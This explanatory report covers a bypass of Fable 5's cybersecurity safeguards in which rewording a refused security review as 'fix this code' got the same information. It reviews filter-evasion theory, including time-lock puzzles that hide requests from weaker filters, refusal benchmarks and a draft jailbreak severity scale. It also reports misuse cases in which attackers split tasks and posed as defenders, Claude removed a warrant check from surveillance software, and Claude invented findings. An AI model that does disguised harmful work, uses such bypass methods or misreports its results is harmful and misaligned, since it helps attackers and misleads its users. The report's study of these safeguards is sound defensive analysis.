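The overlap explains why refusing the review protected so little, but not why Fable 5 treated the two requests differently.

A classifier may have reacted to surface cues, such as the word "security", which appeared in only one of the requests. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5's new classifiers trigger when they detect topics related to cybersecurity, among others. A request to look for security issues mentions that topic, whereas "fix this code" doesn't. A classifier can easily learn to rely on such words if most of its harmful training examples contain them and most of the harmless ones don't.

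Wording has had this effect on other models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend computer networks. Leading language models refused defensive requests with security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer harder to attack) and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware. The study came out in March, before Fable 5, and measured refusals by models in general, so it makes the surface-cue explanation plausible for Amazon's test but does not confirm it.

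Alternatively, the filter may have followed its written policy. Anthropic's July list permits the repair of simple or already identified vulnerabilities, but many requests to find vulnerabilities fall inside the safety margin. A classifier that followed this list might well refuse the review and accept the repair. Some of the flaws in Amazon's test code had already been identified, since they came from a public catalogue.

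There are two problems with this explanation. Anthropic published the list after the model's return and described it as the current intended behaviour, so the rules in early June may have been different. And in its redeployment post, Anthropic called the technique a bypass that gave access to a task inside the safety margin. If that is right, the system was supposed to block what the researchers obtained. But Anthropic wrote the post after more than two weeks of talks with the government and may have chosen its words diplomatically. Moussouris flatly denies that asking for fixes and tests bypasses any safeguard.

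The refusal may also have come from the model itself. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones, and the wording of a request can affect which it does. "Fix this code" is a plain instruction of the kind coding models are repeatedly trained to follow. A request to search for security issues looks more like those the model has learned to decline.

These explanations can overlap, since the policy could itself create the surface cue. If the list of permitted content includes repairs, Anthropic's published training method will produce many harmless examples of requests to fix code, and the classifier may learn to associate the word "fix" with safety.

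### Evidence that would separate them

Amazon's records could probably show whether a classifier or the model refused. A block by one of Anthropic's classifiers normally triggers a fallback and a notice to the user, while a refusal by the model is part of Fable 5's answer.

Outsiders have one indirect clue that a classifier stopped the review request. Moussouris writes that the researchers also gave the request to "Mythos", and she mentions a refusal only by Fable 5. If she means Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity classifiers, the model's own training can't easily explain the difference, so a classifier probably caused it. But she may mean the older Mythos Preview, which is a different model, and she never says outright that Mythos complied.

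Even if a classifier was responsible, Amazon's two requests can't show whether it responded to surface cues or applied the policy, because they differ in two ways. One is for a review and mentions security, while the other is for a repair and doesn't. A proper comparison would use review and repair requests for the same code, each with and without a mention of security.

| Request | If the classifier relies on the mention of security | If the policy permits repair but restricts review |
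|---|---|---|
| Review, security mentioned | Blocks | Blocks |
| Review, security not mentioned | Allows | Blocks |
| Repair, security mentioned | Blocks | Allows |
| Repair, security not mentioned | Allows | Allows |

Results are public only for the top and bottom rows, where both explanations predict the same outcome. Testing the two middle rows would show which explanation fits better. Testers would have to repeat each request many times and on many files, because a single refusal may be chance. They would also need a mixture of simple and subtle flaws, since under the policy only repairs of simple or already identified flaws count as benign. Running the same set on Mythos 5 would show how many refusals remain without cybersecurity classifiers, and therefore how much the model's own training contributes.

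Outsiders can no longer run this comparison on the system Amazon tested, because Anthropic changed the classifiers before it reopened Fable 5. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. So a classifier can learn to recognise the technique, but that figure doesn't explain why the earlier one let it through.

### Early theory about refusals and wording

The idea that a model's training goals can conflict comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two reasons why safety training fails and called the first "competing objectives". A model learns to predict text, then to follow instructions and avoid harm, and a request can set these goals against each other. The usual training method makes some conflict unavoidable, because it penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour while it learns to refuse.

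The other reason was "mismatched generalisation". A model learns its general skills from a wide variety of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it can have skills that its safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 could understand some unusual forms of request that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, and that it didn't always refuse them, which gave it a weakness the older model lacked.

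"Fix this code" doesn't fit the first idea very well, because the request puts no special pressure on the model to comply. The form of the request isn't unusual either, but mismatched generalisation could still apply if Fable 5's safety training mostly used requests that looked like security work and included few ordinary edits whose answers contain the same information.

Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not by itself solve either problem. They also argued for "safety-capability parity", the principle that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker filter may be unable to interpret the text it checks. Later results only partly support this. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers for weapons questions held up well in testing despite using far less compute than the model they guarded, though their probe can use some of that model's internal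 representations.

The 2023 study is limited as evidence about Fable 5. The team could observe closed commercial models only from the outside, so it could confirm its hypotheses only indirectly. It counted any on-topic answer as a safety failure, without grading the answer's quality or accuracy. It also tested how models refuse, not separate classifiers. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) likewise attributes some failures to safety training that fits its limited examples too closely.

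### The limits of judging output by its meaning

Other researchers have asked whether any filter could reliably separate harmful answers from harmless ones. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) define a filter as a function that returns a text unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set P, and otherwise replaces it with something from P, such as a refusal. The hard part is deciding what belongs to P. A filter can look for particular strings, which is easy but crude, or classify the text by its meaning, which for a computer program includes what the program does when it runs.

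The paper's first result applies Rice's theorem, from 1953. Under this theorem, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, such as deleting the user's files. A filter that tries to judge code by its behaviour therefore can't be right about all code.

The proof concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't technically apply to real machines or to answers of limited length. They cite antivirus software as a sign that the practical problem is still hard, but it also suggests that imperfect detection can be useful. Rice's theorem allows for a filter that correctly classifies nearly all the code people write, or one that blocks everything it can't verify, including some harmless code.

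Their second result does cover answers of limited length. Suppose a model can rewrite its answer in any code that the user can reverse but the filter can't. The coded answer carries the same forbidden content as the plain one, so a filter based on meaning should block it too. But any harmless-looking text could be a forbidden answer in some such code. The filter can't rule this out for any text, so to be consistent it has to permit everything or nothing.

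This result depends on the strong assumptions that the model can apply whatever encoding the user chooses and that the filter sees only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues note that the strict version of the result doesn't cover filters that also use the request, and that they didn't consider methods based on a model's internal workings. Fable 5's safeguards use both the request and the model's internal workings. Glukhov and colleagues also describe how a user could assemble something forbidden from separate, harmless-looking answers, a problem that remains even when the filter reads each request.

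A patch loosely resembles a coded answer. It expresses a finding in another form, and a reader who has the original code can recover that finding. The original code serves as the key, but nobody has to hide it, because the filter can have it too.

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a problem of computer security, where people routinely manage risks they can't eliminate. They suggest controlling access and monitoring what users do. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5 and its 30-day record of traffic follow the same approach.

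### The limits of filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies a different handicap. A developer usually wants a filter to use much less computation than the model, so the model can do calculations that the filter can't. The paper proves that this difference can be used to hide a harmful request from the filter.

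The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The sender chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, n = pq, together with a starting number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after raising r to the power 2^t and dividing by n. Anyone who knows only n and r has to square the number t times, one step after another, and extra computers don't speed this up. The sender knows p and q and can take a shortcut, by first reducing the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

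The sender locks a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle. Writing an ordinary prompt involves many arbitrary word choices. The sender uses the locked request to make those choices, so the prompt reads like any other. Ball and colleagues then construct a model that recovers the locked request from the word choices, takes the time to solve the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and can't tell that the prompt contains one.

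The result holds only if secure time-lock puzzles exist, as many cryptographers believe they do. The filter must also be significantly faster than the model and have no access to the model's internals, and there must be a wide variety of innocent prompts. Under these conditions, Ball and colleagues prove that there is a model that no such filter can protect. They don't prove this for every model, and they concede that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. In further versions of the proof, the model shares a secret with the attacker or publishes a key for attackers to use. Even far more powerful filters then fail, but these versions require the developer to be running a model that actively helps the attacker.

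They defend contrived examples with a case from 2016, when thieves stole more than $60 million by exploiting a weakness in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had once seemed purely theoretical. The case is a fair warning against dismissing the proof, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how often a real filter will fail, and the theorem gives no estimate either.

Ball and colleagues have a similar result for filters that read the answer along with the prompt. For any model, they can construct another model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's harmless ones. This is true even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The result depends largely on the definition of harm, which stands for real-world effects that neither the model nor the filter can check. They note that an output filter is trivial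 to build where people can easily recognise a harmful answer.

The team concludes from these results that developers can't make a model safe with filters that have no access to its internals. Fable 5's first-stage probe has that access, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it and leaves open whether the probe is reliable.

Both sets of proofs rely on something the filter can't see, such as a secret code or a locked request. "Fix this code" hides nothing like that. The filter can compare the original code with the patch and work out where the flaw was, as any reader can. A more powerful filter might also judge how subtle the flaw is, but it still couldn't tell from the code whether the person asking intends to repair the software or to attack someone who uses it.

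## Other cases of prohibited output obtained through ordinary coding tasks

Other AI models have also produced prohibited output in response to routine coding requests, many of which came from spies and criminals rather than testers. Some users supplied malicious code and asked for an ordinary edit. Others asked for harmless-looking code and concealed its purpose. Still others split a harmful project into many small tasks, none of which looked suspicious by itself. Attackers often combined these methods.

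Most attackers seem to want code from AI. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. The sample excludes anyone who disguised the work well enough to avoid being caught.

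### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group breaking into organisations' networks with Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit files and run programs on a computer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

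The operators built software around Claude that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of the model. They worded each job as a routine request, and no copy had information about the wider attack. They also claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so it considers this pretence the key to the operation. The tools also looked normal, because the group relied mostly on open-source programs that professional security testers use.

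Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, such as whether to start breaking into a network and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the activity but didn't explain what it counted as a unit of work. The figure is therefore good evidence that the model did most of the hands-on work, but not a precise measurement.

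Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance claiming to have login details that didn't work. The operators had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The pretence worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but the sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it. Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations and the authorities. It then improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began work on earlier detection of attacks that unfold over many requests.

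Critics in the security industry objected that Anthropic had published almost nothing that others could check. The report contained no code samples, no records of network traffic and no "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that let defenders look for the same attacker in their own systems. Anthropic had attributed the operation to a Chinese state group with "high confidence", as the trade publication SecureWorld reported in *Anthropic* (2025), but critics asked why such a group would run a secret operation through an American company's service when it had plenty of Chinese models to choose from.

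The lack of evidence is the more serious complaint, because nearly every detail of the case comes from one company describing its own product. The choice of an American model is less puzzling now that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has described Russian, Iranian and other Chinese-speaking operators who also used Claude. The report includes indicators of compromise for several of them. These accounts come from Anthropic too, but a July 2026 report from Microsoft gives one of them some outside support. Microsoft's report describes an attack method involving hotel Wi-Fi, which Anthropic says a Russian espionage group carried out with Claude's help.

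### Work split over many sessions

The September report shows more clearly how splitting up a project affects refusals. An Iranian operator, GTG-30006, used free Claude accounts to build malware and fake login pages for use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The operator got further by breaking the projects into individually harmless web-development tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards were less consistent when the operator spread this work over later, smaller sessions. The company gives no refusal rate for the smaller tasks, so the size of the difference is unknown.

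Such tasks get through because a page that imitates a login screen needs much the same layout and styling as a real one, and web developers often ask for help with login screens. The malicious part may be one small component, which the operator can request on another day.

Newer models seem better at noticing a harmful project as it develops within a single conversation. Reviewers who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic saw it judge later requests in light of what the earlier ones had produced. In tests about violent extremism, it also rejected attempts to "start fresh" partway through. Those tests weren't about coding, and the model can't make these connections when the earlier requests are in a different session it can't access.

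OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. In that case, even a developer that monitored every session on its own service would see only the tasks the attacker chose to do there.

### Purposes that users conceal

In 2025, Google described a case that closely resembles Amazon's test. An attacker asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to identify vulnerabilities on a system the attacker had already compromised, and Gemini declined on safety grounds. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a security exercise, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. According to Google, the attacker kept using this excuse for several weeks. Google also saw attackers pose as cybersecurity researchers.

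As with Fable 5, the model refused one request and accepted another that sought much the same information, but the attacker in Google's case had to lie to get it, which wasn't necessary with Fable 5. A false claim at least gives a developer something to investigate, particularly if the same account repeats it for weeks.

Attackers don't always need a cover story, because they may never have to say who will use the software they ask for. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it associates with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Claude refused their explicit requests to profile people and write propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. One unit used Claude to build and debug tools including a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times utility and collected the identities of social media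 users.

The same problem occurs outside cybersecurity. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to develop guidance software for a rocket and other missiles. Its members concealed the software's purpose and divided the work between sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong, much as any programmer asks a coding assistant why a program failed.

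When the purpose of a request is unclear, a model can ask about it. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model from 2026, tends to raise concerns earlier than its predecessor and may ask what a program is for before starting work. Asking gives users a chance to explain themselves, but they can lie. In the September tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. False claims like those made in the 2025 campaign therefore remain a problem for recent models, at least when they run without additional safeguards.

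### Harmful code in the supplied file

In other cases, the evidence was in the code itself. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 set up AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. An Iranian group used Claude while altering an open-source tool for stealing login credentials, apparently to make the result harder to analyse.

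Requests to debug malware are another example. In *Google Reports Hackers Using Gemini to Develop Malware and Conduct End-to-End Cyberattacks* (2026), ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, summarised Google's finding that state-backed groups had used Gemini to write, refine and debug code, which significantly sped up their malware development.

A very small edit can also do serious damage. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a telephone surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the component that produces a dossier on any phone number. Programmers routinely remove outdated checks from software, but this check was a legal protection for nearly everyone in the country with a phone. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban didn't shut down the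 platform, which was already running on local computers with other AI models.

These are the easiest cases for a filter, at least in principle. The malware or surveillance code is part of the request, so a classifier can flag it without inferring who the user is. The classifier still has to recognise what the code does, possibly from a small part of a large project, and allow for security researchers who study malware.

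### Where Fable 5 fits

Amazon's test is closest to the cases of concealed purpose, because the words "fix this code" don't reveal what the user will do with the repairs. Amazon's researchers weren't planning an attack, but they showed what someone planning one could ask for.

The test also resembles the malware cases, because the sensitive information was in the file and the instruction didn't mention it. But a filter can reasonably block most edits to a program that steals passwords, while programs with security flaws are the ones that most need editing.

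Splitting up the work had little to do with it, since the basic request was a single short instruction.

An attacker who asks Fable 5 to "fix this code" hasn't lied about anything, so unlike in the Google case, there is no cover story to check.

However, there is no public sign that attackers exploited this gap. The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All of its cyber cases involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This is only mildly reassuring, because Fable 5 had been public for only about two months of that period and misuse that looks like normal maintenance is especially hard to detect.

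### How often coding models refuse

Threat reports describe a few striking cases but can't show how often models comply. Researchers have built benchmarks, standard sets of test requests, to measure this. Young and Moody (2026) reviewed 13 of them in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*. The benchmarks range from 100 to 12,662 requests and differ in how they define harm and score responses, so their refusal rates can't be compared directly. Comparisons within a single benchmark are more useful, and three of the benchmarks compare plain-language requests with requests that include code.

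RMCBench, by Chen and colleagues (2024), has 473 requests for malicious code. Some describe the program in words, while others supply code and ask the model to produce more from it. JAWS-Bench, by Saha and colleagues (2025), has 464 tasks for coding agents, which are models that can work on files and run commands. The agents start with a written request, a single unfinished malicious program, or a larger malicious project with a piece missing. RedCode, by Guo and colleagues (2024), gives agents risky operations, some described in words and some written as code, to carry out in an isolated test environment.

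| Benchmark | Models | Plain-language requests | Requests with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 11 | 40.36% refused | 11.52% refused |
| JAWS-Bench | 7, as agents | 61% accepted | About 71% successful with one file, 75% with several |
| RedCode | 19, as agents | Refused less often | Refused more often |

In RMCBench, models refused plain-language requests about three and a half times as often as requests with code. JAWS-Bench shows a difference in the same direction, but its plain-language figure counts every request that an agent agreed to attempt, while its code figures count only attempts scored as successful. Success is presumably harder than agreement, so the true gap in willingness may be larger than the reported one.

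RedCode found the opposite. One likely reason is that its code samples explicitly show the dangerous operation the agent is asked to run, while a description in words can make it sound routine. In the other two benchmarks, the harmful program is already partly written, and the model only has to continue it. Adding code to a request therefore doesn't always weaken a model's refusals. The effect may depend on whether the code makes the danger more obvious or makes the task look more like normal programming.

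In another RedCode result, more directly relevant to Amazon's test, agents rejected risky operations on the operating system more readily than they rejected code with technical bugs. Buggy code looks like something to work on and is less obviously harmful than deleting someone's files.

JAWS-Bench measured both how often agents agreed to write malicious code and whether that code worked. When the agents received only a written request, 27% of the attacks ran from start to finish. In the larger projects, 32% of the agents' outputs were attack code that someone could have used immediately. Most of the time, then, agents that complied did not produce immediately usable code, although an attacker with some skill could probably have repaired part of it. Saha and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often when a model worked as an agent as when it only answered prompts.

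In unpublished tests of 13 specialised coding models, Young and Moody found that the models almost always refused to explain harmful techniques but refused matching requests for working code less often. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. For safety, models should refuse the code more often, since it saves an attacker more effort than an explanation does.

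Many benchmarks mix the two kinds of request, which hides this difference. For *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), the same researchers had five AI models sort 6,675 requests from eight benchmarks. By majority vote, the models classified 4,748 as requests for working code and 1,923 as requests for harmful knowledge, and left four undecided. Nearly 30% of the requests in a collection meant to test whether models refuse to write malicious code were therefore requests for information. At least four of the five models agreed on 95% of the requests. The study did not measure how often coding models refuse either kind.

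Other benchmarks test the situations in the threat reports more directly. MOCHA, by Wahed and colleagues (2025), spreads a malicious project over several conversation turns. Across 20 models, average refusal rates ranged from 13.0% to 54.5% for closed commercial models and from 2.5% to 49.0% for openly available ones. One model's rate fell by 54.1 percentage points in the multi-turn tests. Chua's CIRCLE (2025) tests seven OpenAI and Google models that can run code. The models refused few requests to overload the computer, even when the purpose was plain, and refused fewer still when the requests looked harmless. Across all risky requests, OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% and its GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%.

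A model can produce harmful code even when the user has no bad intentions. Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 1,559 innocent-looking programming requests that had led four models to include links to scam websites in their code. They then tested the requests on seven newer models, and between 12.7% and 43.8% of the answers contained malicious code. The team had selected these requests because they caused the problem, so the rate for everyday programming is surely much lower. A filter designed only to detect malicious users would miss these answers.

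Most of these results come from old models. In September 2026, Anthropic ran an updated version of its test of malicious and permitted coding requests, again without the extra safeguards.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |

These refusal rates are much higher than those in most of the older benchmarks, though the requests differ too much for an exact comparison. They are also roughly the same as Claude's refusal rate for openly malicious requests from the Iranian operator GTG-30006, which was nine in ten. Anthropic's examples of malicious requests are similarly blunt, such as creating malware or building software to monitor someone without consent. A high refusal rate on such requests is useful, but it is little evidence of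 how the same models respond when someone asks for a harmless-looking piece of the same program.

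## Whether "fix this code" was a jailbreak, and how serious

A refusal rate shows how often a model complies, but not how much its compliance matters. People disagreed about the latter after Amazon's test, and much of the argument came from using "jailbreak" in different senses. Calling "fix this code" a jailbreak could mean that it got past a safeguard, that the answers were harmful, or that an attacker gained a new ability. A request can do one of these without the others. For example, a prompt that gets a chatbot to swear against its instructions gets past a safeguard but harms nobody. Working malware is harmful, but a model that writes it gives little help to a criminal who could have downloaded the same program for free.

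### Whether the request got past a safeguard

Anthropic's use of the word "jailbreak" shifted during June. Just after the launch, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must both bypass the model's core safeguards and give meaningful help with something high-risk, such as developing a bioweapon or carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack. Amazon's finding would probably not meet that definition. But after the export-control order, Anthropic described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as quoted in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

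By 30 June, Anthropic was using "jailbreak" for any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, and it distinguished three kinds by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks only behaviour within the safety margin, or sometimes slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then, including Amazon's, to be minor.

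The later definition is better because it lets people agree that a safeguard failed even when they disagree about the damage. Under the earlier one, a developer could deny that a jailbreak had happened by arguing that the output was harmless.

Moussouris doesn't consider it even a minor jailbreak. In her post for Luta Security, she counts fixing bugs, explaining the fixes and testing them as everyday defensive work, so getting a model to do these things doesn't bypass a guardrail. She sees a precedent in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, which added controls on "intrusion software" in 2013. The wording was so broad that it accidentally covered people who report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. Moussouris spent years on the US expert group that renegotiated it and eventually won exemptions for defensive work.

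Her argument shows that Fable 5 should have helped, but not that Anthropic had set it up to help. Anthropic says the safeguards were supposed to block what the researchers obtained. If so, the request did get past a safeguard, though perhaps a badly placed one. Anthropic's later policy change supports her view that it was badly placed. Since September, Fable 5.1 has allowed every user to search source code for vulnerabilities, so it would presumably do the review that Fable 5 refused, and nobody would need to ask for a repair instead.

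The one exploit demonstration is harder to excuse as part of a margin of "probably harmless" requests, even though defenders do write small exploits to test their patches. Anthropic said on 30 June that the technique involved only routine defensive work, but the list it published a few days later puts exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the same exploit can serve either purpose.

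The test itself did no harm, since the researchers used known or planted flaws. Whether the same patches would help an attacker depends on whose code it is and whether its users have installed a fix, and neither the request nor the answer shows either of these things.

### The government's reasoning

Neither the Commerce Department nor Amazon has published its own assessment of how serious the finding was, so the case for the order comes mostly from press accounts. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. CNAS reports that the administration called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner".

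This argument is mainly about the guardrail and hardly depends on which flaws Amazon's researchers found. Only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities, and within days of the launch someone had bypassed one of them with three ordinary words. An official who heard this could reasonably wonder what a hostile intelligence service would manage with a month and a large budget. It was then natural to demand that the developer repair the guardrail or withdraw the model. According to David Sacks, Amodei refused this demand.

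The weak step in the argument is inferring from a failure at the edge of the safeguards that they would also fail at the centre. If the safety margin is wide, a small failure may allow only low-risk work, and a classifier that misses an ordinary code repair may still detect a request to build a chain of exploits. Someone could settle this by trying the same technique, and variations on it, on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. If anyone in government ran that test before the order, the results aren't public.

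Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original safeguards and the new ones, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Jeffrey Kessler later named CAISI as the source of the evaluation behind the order. The two statements are compatible if officials believed that even very strong safeguards were too weak for this model. Reports that officials were holding out for safeguards nobody could bypass support this explanation. But this account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, which gave it after reaching a settlement with the department that CAISI belongs to.

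Some supporters of tighter AI rules disliked the decision too. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told CyberScoop that export restrictions on advanced models might sometimes be justified but needed a transparent process based on risk. He questioned whether security or hostility to Anthropic had driven this decision.

Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer may have contributed to the controls, because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". She serves on one of the Commerce Department's own technical advisory committees.

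### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main evidence that attackers gained nothing new is a comparison it ran after the order, in which it gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that "many less capable models" could identify the same vulnerabilities, and names three of them. It also says that every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, and names eight.

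| Model | Developer | Named as finding the same vulnerabilities | Named as producing the same exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | No | Yes |
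| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | No | Yes |

Anthropic named the three models only as examples, so a "No" in the table doesn't mean that the model failed. Still, the wording suggests finding the flaws was the harder task. The exploit demonstration must have been fairly easy if Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model from 2025, could produce it.

Opus 4.8 matters most here because it is also Fable 5's fallback. Moussouris mentions no refusal by Opus in Amazon's test, so the safeguard, working as designed, might have sent the code to a model that would review it. The block provided very little protection for flaws of this difficulty.

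Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese company, so a US export control can't take it away from anyone. Luta Security makes the same point about foreign models and open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Moussouris expected many of these models to match Fable and Mythos within months.

The comparison has a serious limit, though, because Amazon's flaws were easy enough for several models to find. They can't be used to judge what Fable 5 would have found in harder code. Anthropic showed that the technique had not exposed any Mythos-level ability, but did not rule out that it could.

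Anthropic also left out the number of attempts, the prompts it gave each model and the number of false alarms. A model that finds a flaw once in 20 tries, among dozens of wrong guesses, is much less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time. Amazon's report is private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison, even though most of the models are easy to get.

### The open letter

On Monday 15 June, three days after the order, security professionals published a letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for the cybersecurity startup Corridor, organised it. Kahn counted about 100 signatures from academics and from people at companies including Nvidia, Google, Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Moussouris signed it but wrote that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper.

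The letter conceded that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but claimed they "are not uniquely good". It said the signers already used other models for security audits, and that GPT-5.5, recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi could review code similarly. It also claimed that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year". CyberScoop adds that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help with finding and patching vulnerabilities.

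The letter's position on code review is well supported. Two weeks later, Anthropic reported that, in its comparison, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8 also came close behind Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test of reproducing known vulnerabilities.

The letter goes too far on exploits. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described Claude Mythos Preview's exploit-writing as a "step-change" over earlier leading models. The team, at Anthropic, was most worried that the model could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them into a complete one. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 later produced working exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic has commercial reasons to advertise its model's strength, but outside evidence points the same way. Kahn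 notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability.

The letter is right that these hacking capabilities had precedents. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats Mythos as a significant advance and an urgent security risk. It also says that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 made a notable jump in February 2026.

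*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some of them also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep the questions for 30 days.

The signers' case against the order required only that Amazon's technique had unlocked nothing unusual. The evidence for that is much better than the evidence for their broader claim that Mythos-class models are unexceptional. The broader claim is also hard to reconcile with their wish to get these models back, because if other models were just as good, defenders would have lost little when Fable 5 went offline.

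### The draft severity scale

When Fable 5 was withdrawn, AI companies and governments had no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Software security has had the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10, for nearly two decades. In early July, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks that help with hacking, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS). Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company that reported the jailbreak is also helping to decide how to rate such reports.

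The scale has five levels: Informational (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High and Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor determines the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences |
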